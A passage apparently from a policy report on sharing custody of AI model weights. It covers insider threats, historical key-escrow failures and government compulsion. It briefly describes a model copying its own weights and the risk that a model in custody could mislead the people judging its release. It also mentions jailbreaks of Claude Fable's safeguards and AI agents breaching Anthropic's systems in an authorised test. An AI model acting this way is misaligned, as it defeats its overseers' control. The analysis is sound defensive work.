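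They also say that powerful models make insiders more dangerous, both because the models are worth stealing and because they can help an employee do harm without stealing anything. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, sometimes in versions without the usual safety filters. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. An employee could have misused it then without copying the weights, so custodians who only guard a stored file would have received no request they could refuse.

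Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators how many employees and contractors can use each model, how many can access the weights, how many can use the unfiltered versions, and how many people the company has flagged as possible risks. A custodian could use those figures to replace the invented 5% with a better-founded estimate, although a low number of flagged people might only mean the company had not looked hard.

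They recommend giving regulators a detailed account of the defences in confidence, because it would also help a malicious insider. Custodians therefore cannot be as open as ICANN. They could publish their names, rules, votes and audit results, as ICANN does, but keep the details of vetting and monitoring private.

### The arrest at OpenAI

An insider might seek information without accessing the weights, as an arrest in October 2026 illustrates. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a recording device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a conference-room television. OpenAI told the FBI, which arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

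According to the criminal complaint, security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. The room had no camera of its own, so the company installed one. The FBI says the new camera recorded him coming in and checking behind the television. OpenAI also used its own AI models to study the device and work out where it came from.

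The engineer has pleaded not guilty to intercepting conversations, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). Prosecutors had suggested links to the Saudi government, partly because of flights booked for his family. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Prosecutors opposed the release and said that nobody should assume their investigation was over.

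So far, the case is not evidence that a foreign government placed an agent in an AI company. If the allegation is true, it shows that an employee with no access to the weights can still target valuable conversations, and that requiring two people to approve a copy of the weights would not stop this. Custodians would hold equally sensitive meetings. A recording could reveal which custodians were wavering, what they knew about a model's dangers, and when they planned to unlock it.

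OpenAI, which had cameras, investigators and advanced AI models to help, says it found the device within days. A university or small nonprofit that held one share might have none of these. An attacker who needs three of five shares can target the three weakest custodians, so the protection depends heavily on the third weakest.

### What likely custodians have in common

The obvious candidates for custody are government institutes, rival AI companies, cloud companies, research organisations and firms that test AI models. Many of them share staff, funders and suppliers, even though they are formally quite different.

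AI security is a small field. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry and government about what to do first. It was written by researchers from security companies, RAND and other organisations, and their unusually full disclosures of interest show how closely such organisations are connected. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which tests security for both AI developers and governments. Another did his share of the work at RAND and is a co-founder of a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents.

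This is not improper, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. But if a government institute, a developer and a research organisation shared custody, the same firm could easily audit all three. If that firm had a corrupt employee, or missed the same flaw at all three, the custodians' failures would no longer be independent. The custody agreement could require different auditors, although few firms may be qualified.

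Money can create the same kind of link. A nonprofit that gets most of its income from one donor may find it hard to vote against that donor, and two nonprofits with the same donor might amount to little more than one independent custodian. Rival AI companies have more reason to watch one another, but they could also share an interest in approving each other's releases.

Sharing a cloud company is easier to avoid, at least for storage, because a custodian can keep a share of a key on a card in a safe. But if custodians run their approval software on the same company's cloud, one dishonest administrator there might be able to interfere with several approvals. The developer may also rent its computers from that company. If so, the company's staff become insiders once the custodians unlock the model, even if they hold no share of the key.

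Custodians can reduce the risk of relying on the same equipment by buying from different manufacturers. That would cost more and give them more products to test, but a single flaw would be less likely to expose enough shares to unlock the weights. They have less choice about the chips that run the model, because only a handful of companies make them. A defect in a chip's protections could expose the weights no matter how carefully the custodians were chosen.

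Gekker and colleagues found strong support among experts for better protections of this kind, with confidential computing ranked fourth among the most important priorities in AI security and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. These would reduce the number of people everyone has to trust, but the people who design and update the devices would still be insiders. If every custodian used the same supplier, those people would be insiders for all of them.

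Vetting involves a similar trade-off. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, suggest giving developers more access to the US government's staff-vetting programs. Government investigators can probably find out more than an employer could, which would lower the chance that any one custodian is corrupt. But if one government vets every custodian, its mistakes affect the whole group, and it gains a say in who may serve. It would also have trouble vetting foreigners. Eighteen of the 21 people who hold keys or shares for the internet's root come from outside the United States, and requiring American clearance might exclude most of them.

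Inspecting custodians matters as much as choosing them well. Mitch and colleagues studied seven US systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that such systems work less well when any of four elements is weak: capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance, or penalties. Their strictest model for AI developers includes in-person inspections, tests in which the government tries to break in, and protection for whistleblowers. Custodians would need comparable checks, because outsiders cannot easily verify that a custodian is guarding its share as promised. If the government also held a share, it would be an awkward inspector for the same reason that the Justice Department was an awkward auditor of Clipper.

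Location is another common factor. The root key's holders come from many countries, but both sites are in the United States, and APNIC's contributor worries that the American government could keep foreign representatives out. He suggests another site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. Having custodians of model weights in different countries would also make it harder for one court order to reach enough of them.

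The newest common factor is AI. Custodians might use a model to check requests, watch for intruders or summarise evidence about whether a release is safe. Delaney and colleagues advise companies that rely on AI models for security to assess whether those models are trustworthy, and they treat a model that tries to copy its own weights as a threat alongside human insiders. If all five custodians used the same model, a flaw in it could mislead them all in the same way. The worst choice would be the model in custody, or a close relative of it, because five people who are meant to judge independently would all be using its advice on its own release.

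## How escrow and shared-key systems have failed technically

Honest and independent custodians can still fail if their equipment or procedures are flawed. Past failures fall into four groups: users bypassed a check that enforced access, outsiders took over a route built for authorised access, attackers got in through ordinary software nearby, or the rightful holders locked themselves out.

### Weak enforcement: Clipper's 16-bit check

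Clipper relied on the receiving chip to stop anyone from using its cipher, Skipjack, without sending a valid access field for the police. But the chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify that the field contained the real session key. It could only check a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values.

Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype of Tessera, an NSA encryption card for computers that enforced escrow in the same way. He found that a determined user could get a false field past the check by trial and error in about 28 minutes. The user could then communicate with ordinary escrowed devices using full-strength Skipjack encryption, and the police could not use the false field. The *New York Times* ran the story at the top of its front page.

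NIST's reply of 2 June 1994 is reproduced in a mailing-list post, Ferguson's *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994). NIST did not dispute the finding, but said that the flaw did not help eavesdroppers, since conversations stayed as secret as before, and that nobody would wait 28 minutes to start a telephone call. Someone who wanted to avoid the police would more likely use a device without escrow or encrypt the call a second time. Government researchers had known that users could defeat the access field with enough effort, and had accepted this. NIST therefore concluded that the "basic design objective" had been met.

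According to a technical fact sheet, the check was so short because equipment makers agreed to one only if the whole field stayed within 128 bits. They had at first opposed any check, because it would let a single transmission error block a call. The session key took 80 bits and the chip's serial number took 32, which left 16 for the check. An early design had a 25-bit serial number, which would have allowed a 23-bit check and raised the 28 minutes to about 60 hours. A 64-bit check would have raised it to some 15 billion years, but the field would have grown to 176 bits.

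NIST's answer was fair for live telephone calls but less convincing for email and stored files, which can easily wait half an hour. According to the fact sheet, the NSA had already strengthened the production version of Tessera. The argument about simpler methods also counted against the system itself, because if determined users could just encrypt twice, even a perfect check would not have given the police what the designers promised.

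With model weights, the developer would be the one trying to get around the check. Modern digital signatures would avoid the weakness of Clipper's 16-bit checksum because they are far too long to guess. A more likely mistake is to put a strong check on only one way of running the model. An enclave might require signatures from three custodians before it runs a model, while the developer runs another copy on an ordinary machine, much as a Clipper user could add a second layer of encryption.

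Outside experts had examined Clipper's cipher, but the flaw was in the part that enforced escrow. Reviewers of a custody system should therefore try to evade it from the developer's position, with the developer's equipment and staff, as well as trying to break in from outside.

### Access routes that outsiders can take over

The British government's design had a different weakness, in how it would recover from a theft. In March 1996 the information security branch of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published a protocol for encrypted email between government departments. The protocol was supposed to keep mail secure while allowing access to keys for data recovery or law enforcement, and the government hoped businesses and other European countries would adopt it too.

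Anderson and Roe (1997), in *The GCHQ Protocol and Its Problems*, explain how an authority in each department would supply the keys. Simplified, the keys for receiving mail came from two calculations:

> master key shared by two departments, with the user's name → the user's seed key
>
> seed key, with the date → the user's key for that day

Both departments' authorities could work out any user's key when needed, so escrow required no store of individual keys. But a thief who copied Bob's seed key from a stolen laptop could calculate Bob's key for any day. The authority could cancel Bob's certificates (the signed records that link keys to their owners), but it could not give him a new seed key, because the calculation would give the same result for the same name. Either Bob would have to change his name, or the authority would have to change the master key and issue new seed keys to everyone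 in the department.

Anderson and Roe suggested adding a date to the first calculation so that Bob's replacement key would differ from the stolen one. The flaw was therefore a design error, not an unavoidable result of escrow.

The master key was a harder problem, because anyone who stole it could read all the traffic between two departments. Anderson and Roe knew of banks and satellite television companies that had thought nobody could steal their key, had no plan for recovering from its loss, and had replaced millions of customers' cards after losing it. GCHQ answered that it was "fully aware" of the need to protect such keys and that there were several ways to do so. Anderson and Roe replied that Clipper had at least divided its keys between two agencies, whereas GCHQ proposed a single custodian. They were criticising GCHQ's design, and did not report that anyone had stolen one of its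 master keys.

Anderson and Roe also objected that the authority would generate the keys for signing messages as well as the keys for reading them. Copies of a suspect's bank statements are worthless as evidence if the police officer who holds them can also forge the suspect's cheques. Similarly, permission to monitor a power station's control messages should not include the ability to send them. GCHQ said that users would make their own signing keys where signatures might serve as evidence, but Anderson and Roe found no mechanism for this in the protocol.

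Both criticisms apply to custody of weights. A custodian who receives a key to inspect a model should not be able to use it to approve a release or to sign new software for the machines that run the model. Every key also needs a replacement procedure that does not disrupt everyone else. Custodians can renew their shares quite easily, but a chip whose secret key was fixed in the factory is in Bob's position, and the only remedy for a stolen key may be a new chip.

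Telephone switches, the computers that connect calls, have a built-in function that can copy a conversation to the police when a court orders a wiretap. In Greece, outsiders used this function against the government. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the intrusion from parliamentary testimony and technical documents in *The Athens Affair* (2007).

The switches belonged to Vodafone Greece and came from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson, which supplied the wiretap system in two parts. One part copied the calls. The other, which was optional, managed the wiretap requests and kept a list of them, so that an auditor could look for wiretaps without a matching request. An upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying part even though Vodafone had not bought the optional one. The company could now tap its customers' calls but lacked the software that would have shown whether anyone was doing so.

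In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed software that operated the copying function directly and hid itself from the company's technicians. The software sent copies of calls from about 100 phones to a set of prepaid mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy. The network encrypted calls over the air but not inside the switches, where the intruders attacked. Model weights are similarly exposed because they are readable in the memory of the machines that run them.

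The wiretaps lasted about seven months and were discovered by accident. On 24 January 2005 some text messages failed to arrive, Vodafone asked Ericsson for help, and on 4 March Ericsson reported finding unauthorised software. Vodafone removed it four days later, which probably warned the intruders before anyone could trace them. Vodafone later erased access records during an upgrade and destroyed a visitors' book under its ordinary retention policy. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million. Greece's decree on lawful wiretapping procedures took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after the illegal wiretaps ended. Nobody had publicly identified the culprits by 2007, but in 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an alleged American intelligence operative.

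In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis notes that Blaze saw the Greek cellphone tapping affair as evidence that built-in wiretap functions become inviting targets. Steven Bellovin, in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), urged everyone who designs or runs a system to pay attention to logs, including those kept for reasons other than security.

The Greek switches had no divided keys, so the case is not evidence against thresholds, but it shows why it matters where a threshold is enforced. Even if Vodafone had bought the management software and required five people to approve each request, the intruders could still have bypassed them, because the copying function worked without approval. A custody system has the same weakness if an ordinary program counts votes and then unlocks the weights. It is much stronger if decrypting the weights mathematically requires the custodians' shares,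 because an intruder who bypasses the voting program still has no key.

Unused functions are also a security risk. Custodians might want an emergency override in case several of them become unreachable, and a supplier might install one in every machine and leave it switched off. An intruder could switch it on, as happened with Vodafone's copying function.

The Salt Typhoon intrusions show that the danger persisted after the Greek case. Since 1994, federal law has required US telephone companies to keep their networks capable of court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about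 court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

The intruders in Greece had listened to calls. The agencies did not say that these hackers had used the wiretap systems to do the same, but the information about requests was valuable in itself, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. Custodians of weights would keep similar records, which could reveal which unreleased models exist, which ones worry their developers, and who wants access to them. The custodians would need these records for audits, so they would have to protect them.

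### Replacing the lock instead of stealing the key

An attacker can also take over an access route by changing whose key opens it. Encryption keys start as random numbers, so anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual EC, a random number generator the NSA had promoted. Dual EC relied on two public constants. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen the constants might also know a secret number that connected them. Anyone who knew that number could use a short sample of the generator's output to predict the rest.

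Dual EC could therefore work as unannounced key escrow, and outsiders could not tell whether the secret number existed. In 2013, press reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC and withdrew its recommendation of the algorithm in 2014.

Juniper Networks used Dual EC in its firewalls. As precautions, it replaced one of the standard constants with its own and designed the software to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator. But a programming error made the second generator ineffective. In 2012 somebody replaced Juniper's constant in the code with another, presumably one whose secret they knew. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. For about three years, whoever made the change could probably decrypt recorded traffic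 that the affected firewalls had protected.

The intruders changed one number in Juniper's code, which let them decrypt the traffic without stealing a key from the NSA, or from Juniper if it had one.

This failure may be the most instructive for weight custody, because thresholds don't protect against it. A machine that requires approval from three of five custodians must have a record of who the custodians are, normally a list of their public keys. An intruder who replaces that list with five keys of their own can approve anything without bribing or stealing from a custodian, even if the rule requires all five approvals. Changing the list should therefore be at least as hard as releasing a model, and each custodian should be able to check regularly that every machine still has the right list. Backup protections should also be tested separately, since Juniper's firewalls seemed to work normally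 without theirs.

### Failures in surrounding systems

Attackers often do better by avoiding the strongest defences. On 26 October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through third-party software that Anthropic used for administration, sales, personnel and IT. By Cathedral's account, they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts, and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic program that lets outsiders test the company's systems and report what they find.

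Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said it had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a statement that Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also stopped using the affected products until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed them.

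The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the program's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post*. According to 凤凰网, he considered the findings significant and said that although connecting outside applications to company systems is hard for everyone, Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

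The incident is mildly encouraging because Anthropic seems to have separated the weights from its office software well enough that a break-in to the software did not expose them. But Cathedral was a tester that worked for a short time and said it limited what it touched. A foreign intelligence service that got equally far would keep going, and could use the messages and personnel records to choose whom to approach next.

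Shared custody could make these ordinary systems more important, because five institutions that share control of a model have to send one another requests, evidence and approvals. They would be tempted to use the same calendars, chat programs and document services they use for everything else. An intruder in those systems could alter the safety evidence before a vote, or send the custodians a convincing request for the wrong model, without holding a key share. Custodians can reduce this risk by keeping approvals on separate equipment that displays exactly which file they are about to unlock, and by confirming each request through a second channel.

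Each custodian would also bring its own suppliers, which have suppliers of their own. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces an earlier incident from Anthropic to Mercor, which handles data for AI companies, then to a breach at LiteLLM, a software supplier, and allegedly to a provider of LiteLLM's security credentials. The outsiders got access to a restricted model, which is different from copying its weights. Still, a custodian that had carefully inspected Anthropic might never have heard of the company where the problem started.

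### Lockout: a lost election key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, held an online election. It split the decryption key among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result, so that no two could conspire to read individual votes or count them early. One trustee then lost their share, so nobody could count the votes. The IACR's announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*, called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

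As its designers intended, the system kept the votes secret unless all three trustees took part. A new key could not help because the votes were already encrypted. The IACR annulled the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, and heise online's *WTF* reports that members faced another month of voting.

The journalist Graham Turner reports that the association chose a 2-of-3 threshold for the repeat election and wrote clearer instructions for the trustees. The new rule tolerates one lost share, but it also lets two trustees read the votes without the third, which the old rule was meant to prevent. With the 5% risks assumed in the previous section, the chance of a lockout falls from 14% to 0.7%, while the chance that enough trustees are compromised rises from about 0.01% to 0.7%. This trade-off seems sensible for a society's election,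 but less clearly so for a model that could help somebody build a weapon.

If experts in cryptography can lose a share, so can a government office or a university. Custodians should test their shares regularly, while enough remain to replace any that are lost. In a 3-of-5 scheme, if a test finds one share missing, the other four holders can issue a complete new set. Without tests, the custodians might not discover that three shares were missing until they needed them.

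The risk of lockout also gives developers a reason to cheat. Members of the IACR could vote again, but a developer locked out of its weights would have to pay for a new training run, so it might secretly keep a readable copy. A custody scheme with a credible way to recover from lost shares is easier for an honest developer to follow.

### What the published schemes for weights would face

Few of the proposals for shared control exist as finished products, so the table shows where each design appears vulnerable but does not estimate how often it would fail.

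| Proposal | Weak enforcement | Outsiders take over the route | Surrounding systems | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval inside a company | The company can change its own rule | An intruder takes over two employees' accounts | Very exposed, because approval runs on company systems | Unlikely, because the company can appoint new approvers |
| An agreed program in an enclave | The developer can use a copy outside the enclave | An intruder changes which program or approvers the enclave accepts | Exposed through code review and requests | Unlikely if the developer keeps a copy, likelier if it does not |
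| Model locking | A flaw in the processor lets out readable weights | A thief steals the oversight body's key, but still needs the encrypted file | Exposed when the developer asks to move a model | The developer cannot move the model if the key is lost |
| FlexHEG | One defeated device may be enough to steal the weights | A false rule could reach many chips | Exposed through factories and software updates | Devices may erase their keys, or stop when their rules expire |
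| Splitting the model among its holders | One holder retrains the missing part | An intruder collects the parts from several holders | Each holder has its own weak points | Losing one part stops the model until somebody retrains it |

Every proposal faces problems in its surrounding systems, and cryptography does little to solve them. Current evidence is strongest in this area, and the custodians can improve these systems without waiting for new chips.

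The proposals that restrain the developer most firmly are also the most likely to cause a lockout. Under model locking and flexHEG, the company cannot simply appoint new approvers, so a lost key or an expired rule can lock it out. Designers can reduce this risk with spare shares or a majority vote to extend the rules, but each adds another access route to protect.

FlexHEG would face Juniper's problem on a much larger scale. Requiring every approver's signature works only if each chip checks the signatures against the right list of approvers. Someone who altered that list in the factory, or through a flaw in the update software, could write rules for every affected chip without any genuine signatures.

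## Whether governments can compel the custodians

A government can order the custodians to act and punish them if they refuse, so unlike an intruder, it doesn't need to find a weakness in the custody scheme. It might order them to decrypt the weights, to keep the weights encrypted, or to keep the order secret. Dividing the key among the custodians makes an order to decrypt much harder to enforce, but it gives little protection against an order not to decrypt. It helps against secrecy only if a custodian outside the government's reach learns of the order.

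### The duty to release a Clipper key

Clipper's two escrow agencies had no right to refuse a proper request. The US Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994) came in three versions, for federal wiretaps, state wiretaps and foreign intelligence surveillance. All three required each agency to release its share of the key once it received the right certificate.

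In a federal criminal case, the certificate came from the agency running the wiretap or from the Attorney General. The rules did not require anyone to show the escrow agencies the court order. A government attorney had to confirm the certificate "as soon thereafter as practicable", so the agencies could release a key before any lawyer had vouched for the request. The US Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), which accompanied the rules, promised an attorney's assurance in every case but did not mention that it might come after the key was released. The rules for state wiretaps were stricter on this point, because the chief prosecutor of the state or locality had to make the request.

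People who were wiretapped had almost no remedy if somebody broke these rules. Each version ended with a clause saying it created no rights, and defendants could not use a violation of the procedures to exclude evidence from a lawful wiretap. They could still challenge the wiretap itself. But if the police had a valid court order and then kept the key too long, only the Justice Department was in a position to object. The department had to check for this in federal cases, but checking was optional in state cases.

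Supporters of shared custody want custodians who can say no to a government, which is a job that Clipper's custodians never had.

### Lavabit, Apple and Australia

Lavabit was a small encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users, including Edward Snowden. In June 2013, soon after Snowden's leaks began, a federal court ordered the company to help record who was communicating with his account. The order relied on a law that covers addressing details but not message contents. Ladar Levison, Lavabit's owner, offered to collect the data himself. Prosecutors rejected the offer and got a warrant for the site's private encryption keys, which protected every customer's connection.

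Levison first supplied the keys as eleven pages of tiny print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he provided them in a usable form, which he did two days later. He then closed the service, and a secrecy order prevented him from telling his customers why. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, mainly because he had raised his objections too late.

A single fine was enough because Levison alone held the whole key. If he had shared it with two other Americans, the court could have sent them the same order. Lavabit's servers also needed the key constantly to receive mail, so it could not have stayed in three separate safes. A company that runs a model for the public similarly needs the weights on its servers.

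In its dispute with Apple, the FBI sought new software rather than an existing key. The FBI had a locked iPhone used for work by one of the couple who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would stop the phone from erasing its data after ten wrong guesses and let the FBI try passcodes quickly by computer. The phone would accept the software only if Apple signed it.

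The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other decisions. Apple argued that the Act did not let courts make a company build a new product, and that forcing its engineers to write code would violate their freedom of speech. A judge in New York accepted the argument about the Act in a separate drug case that month. In March the FBI got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help and withdrew its request, so no higher court settled the question.

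Australia answered it with legislation. Its Assistance and Access Act, passed in December 2018, gives the authorities three instruments:

- a technical assistance request, which a company may decline;
- a technical assistance notice, which requires help that the company can already give; and
- a technical capability notice, which can require the company to build a new means of helping.

A company that disobeys a notice can be fined about A$10 million, and anyone who reveals a notice without permission can be imprisoned for up to five years. The Act forbids notices that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products. Critics found the term hard to apply, since a tool built for one phone may work on millions. In the law's early years, agencies relied mostly on voluntary requests. This may reflect restraint by the agencies, or companies may simply have agreed more readily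 because a compulsory notice could follow.

The Australian law was written for communications companies and might not cover a custodian of weights, but it shows how easily a legislature could write one that does. A custodian who cannot open a file alone can object that it is unable to obey an order to open it. That objection fails if the order is to hand over its own share or to help build a way around the scheme.

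### The British notices

Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional feature that keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud backups on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the backups even under a court order. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to provide access to them. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* identifies the power as section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which also bars companies from revealing that they have received a notice. The first notice applied to customers everywhere, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

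In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and told existing users they would have to turn it off. It kept the feature elsewhere and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. After months of talks with the Trump administration, Britain dropped the worldwide demand and issued a second notice limited to British customers, as The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data* reports. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a new case, which became public in August 2026.

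Throughout, the government would neither confirm nor deny that a notice existed. The British information regulator, the ICO, upheld that refusal in February 2026 in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). On 19 November the tribunal rejected the refusal and confirmed that the notice existed. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, reports that the judges found officials had briefed newspapers about the notice with their superiors' approval. The government had also let Apple brief senior American officials, contrary to its own policy.

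The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc notes that it can hear two of Apple's five arguments entirely in public. These concern whether the power extends to interception outside Britain and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

The second argument matters for joint custody. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson who described the notice as simply requiring Apple to "maintain the ability" to help the police. Apple had designed the feature to remove that ability, just as a developer that enters joint custody deliberately gives up the ability to open its weights alone. The British power exists to obtain people's communications and may not apply to a company's own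 model. But a government with a similar power over AI developers could forbid joint custody without approaching the custodians.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

In June 2026, by contrast, the American government ordered Anthropic to withhold something. Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Fable is built on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to fewer customers.

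At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before the company could provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that this included its own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone.

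The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the technique could make Fable work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

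On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to more than 100 American institutions, their foreign staff, and its own foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June but reserved the right to bring them back. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and had promised to work with the government on future releases.

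For those 18 days, the rule for giving either model to a foreigner was

> Anthropic **and** the Commerce Department

This is in effect joint custody, although Commerce held no share of any key. The rule at first applied to Americans as well, because Anthropic could not separate them from its other users. Commerce obtained its veto by sending a letter and can regain it by sending another.

### The legal basis and its weak points

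Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Officials call this notice an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce had mostly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

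The regulation names countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. Under the rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. A person who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the weights. Mayer Brown points to three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department concluded that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

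Commerce's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a large number of another model's answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, access begins to look like a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply is unpersuasive because the rules already exempt a similar case. Giving a foreigner the machine-readable form of a program does not count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

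*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes another theory, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use a regulated hacking tool. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it gives less support to a ban on the whole model, and the letter named the models, not their answers.

No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the order is partisan. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that these letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications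 get. He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models, according to S&P Global (2026).

Most of these doubts would not help a custodian who held weights. Rozenshtein thinks export controls fit weights most clearly, because weights are the technology itself, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release. An order limited to weights would not have affected Anthropic's customers. It would have applied mainly to the company's foreign staff, but also to any foreign institution that kept a copy.

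### Whether weights are speech

A developer or custodian might also object that controls on weights violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. The closest precedent comes from the dispute over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. He sued in 1995.

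In May 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals court agreed with him. They reasoned that the Constitution protects source code because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They accepted that a government may sometimes require a licence before people speak, but found that the export rules did not set a firm deadline for every decision, give officials clear standards, or let a court review a refusal. The third judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool for encrypting data.

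The decision is a weak precedent because the court withdrew it a few months later to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. But a different appeals court held that year, in a case brought by law professor Peter Junger, that source code is protected speech.

Weights fit this reasoning less well than Snuffle's source code did, because programmers can read source code, but nobody can learn what a model's developer thinks by reading a trillion numbers. The judges in Bernstein's case expressly left open the status of machine-readable code, which weights resemble more closely. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study them, and a court could see that as a scientific exchange like Bernstein's.

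Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This seems sensible, because the safeguards Bernstein's judges wanted are useful even if weights turn out not to be speech. An official who must decide by a deadline, apply a published standard and defend the decision in court is less likely to act out of favouritism. The June letters offered little of this. Spencer Fane notes that the last of them gave no criteria for bringing the controls back and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, although a still-unpublished federal framework for frontier models might supply some of these.

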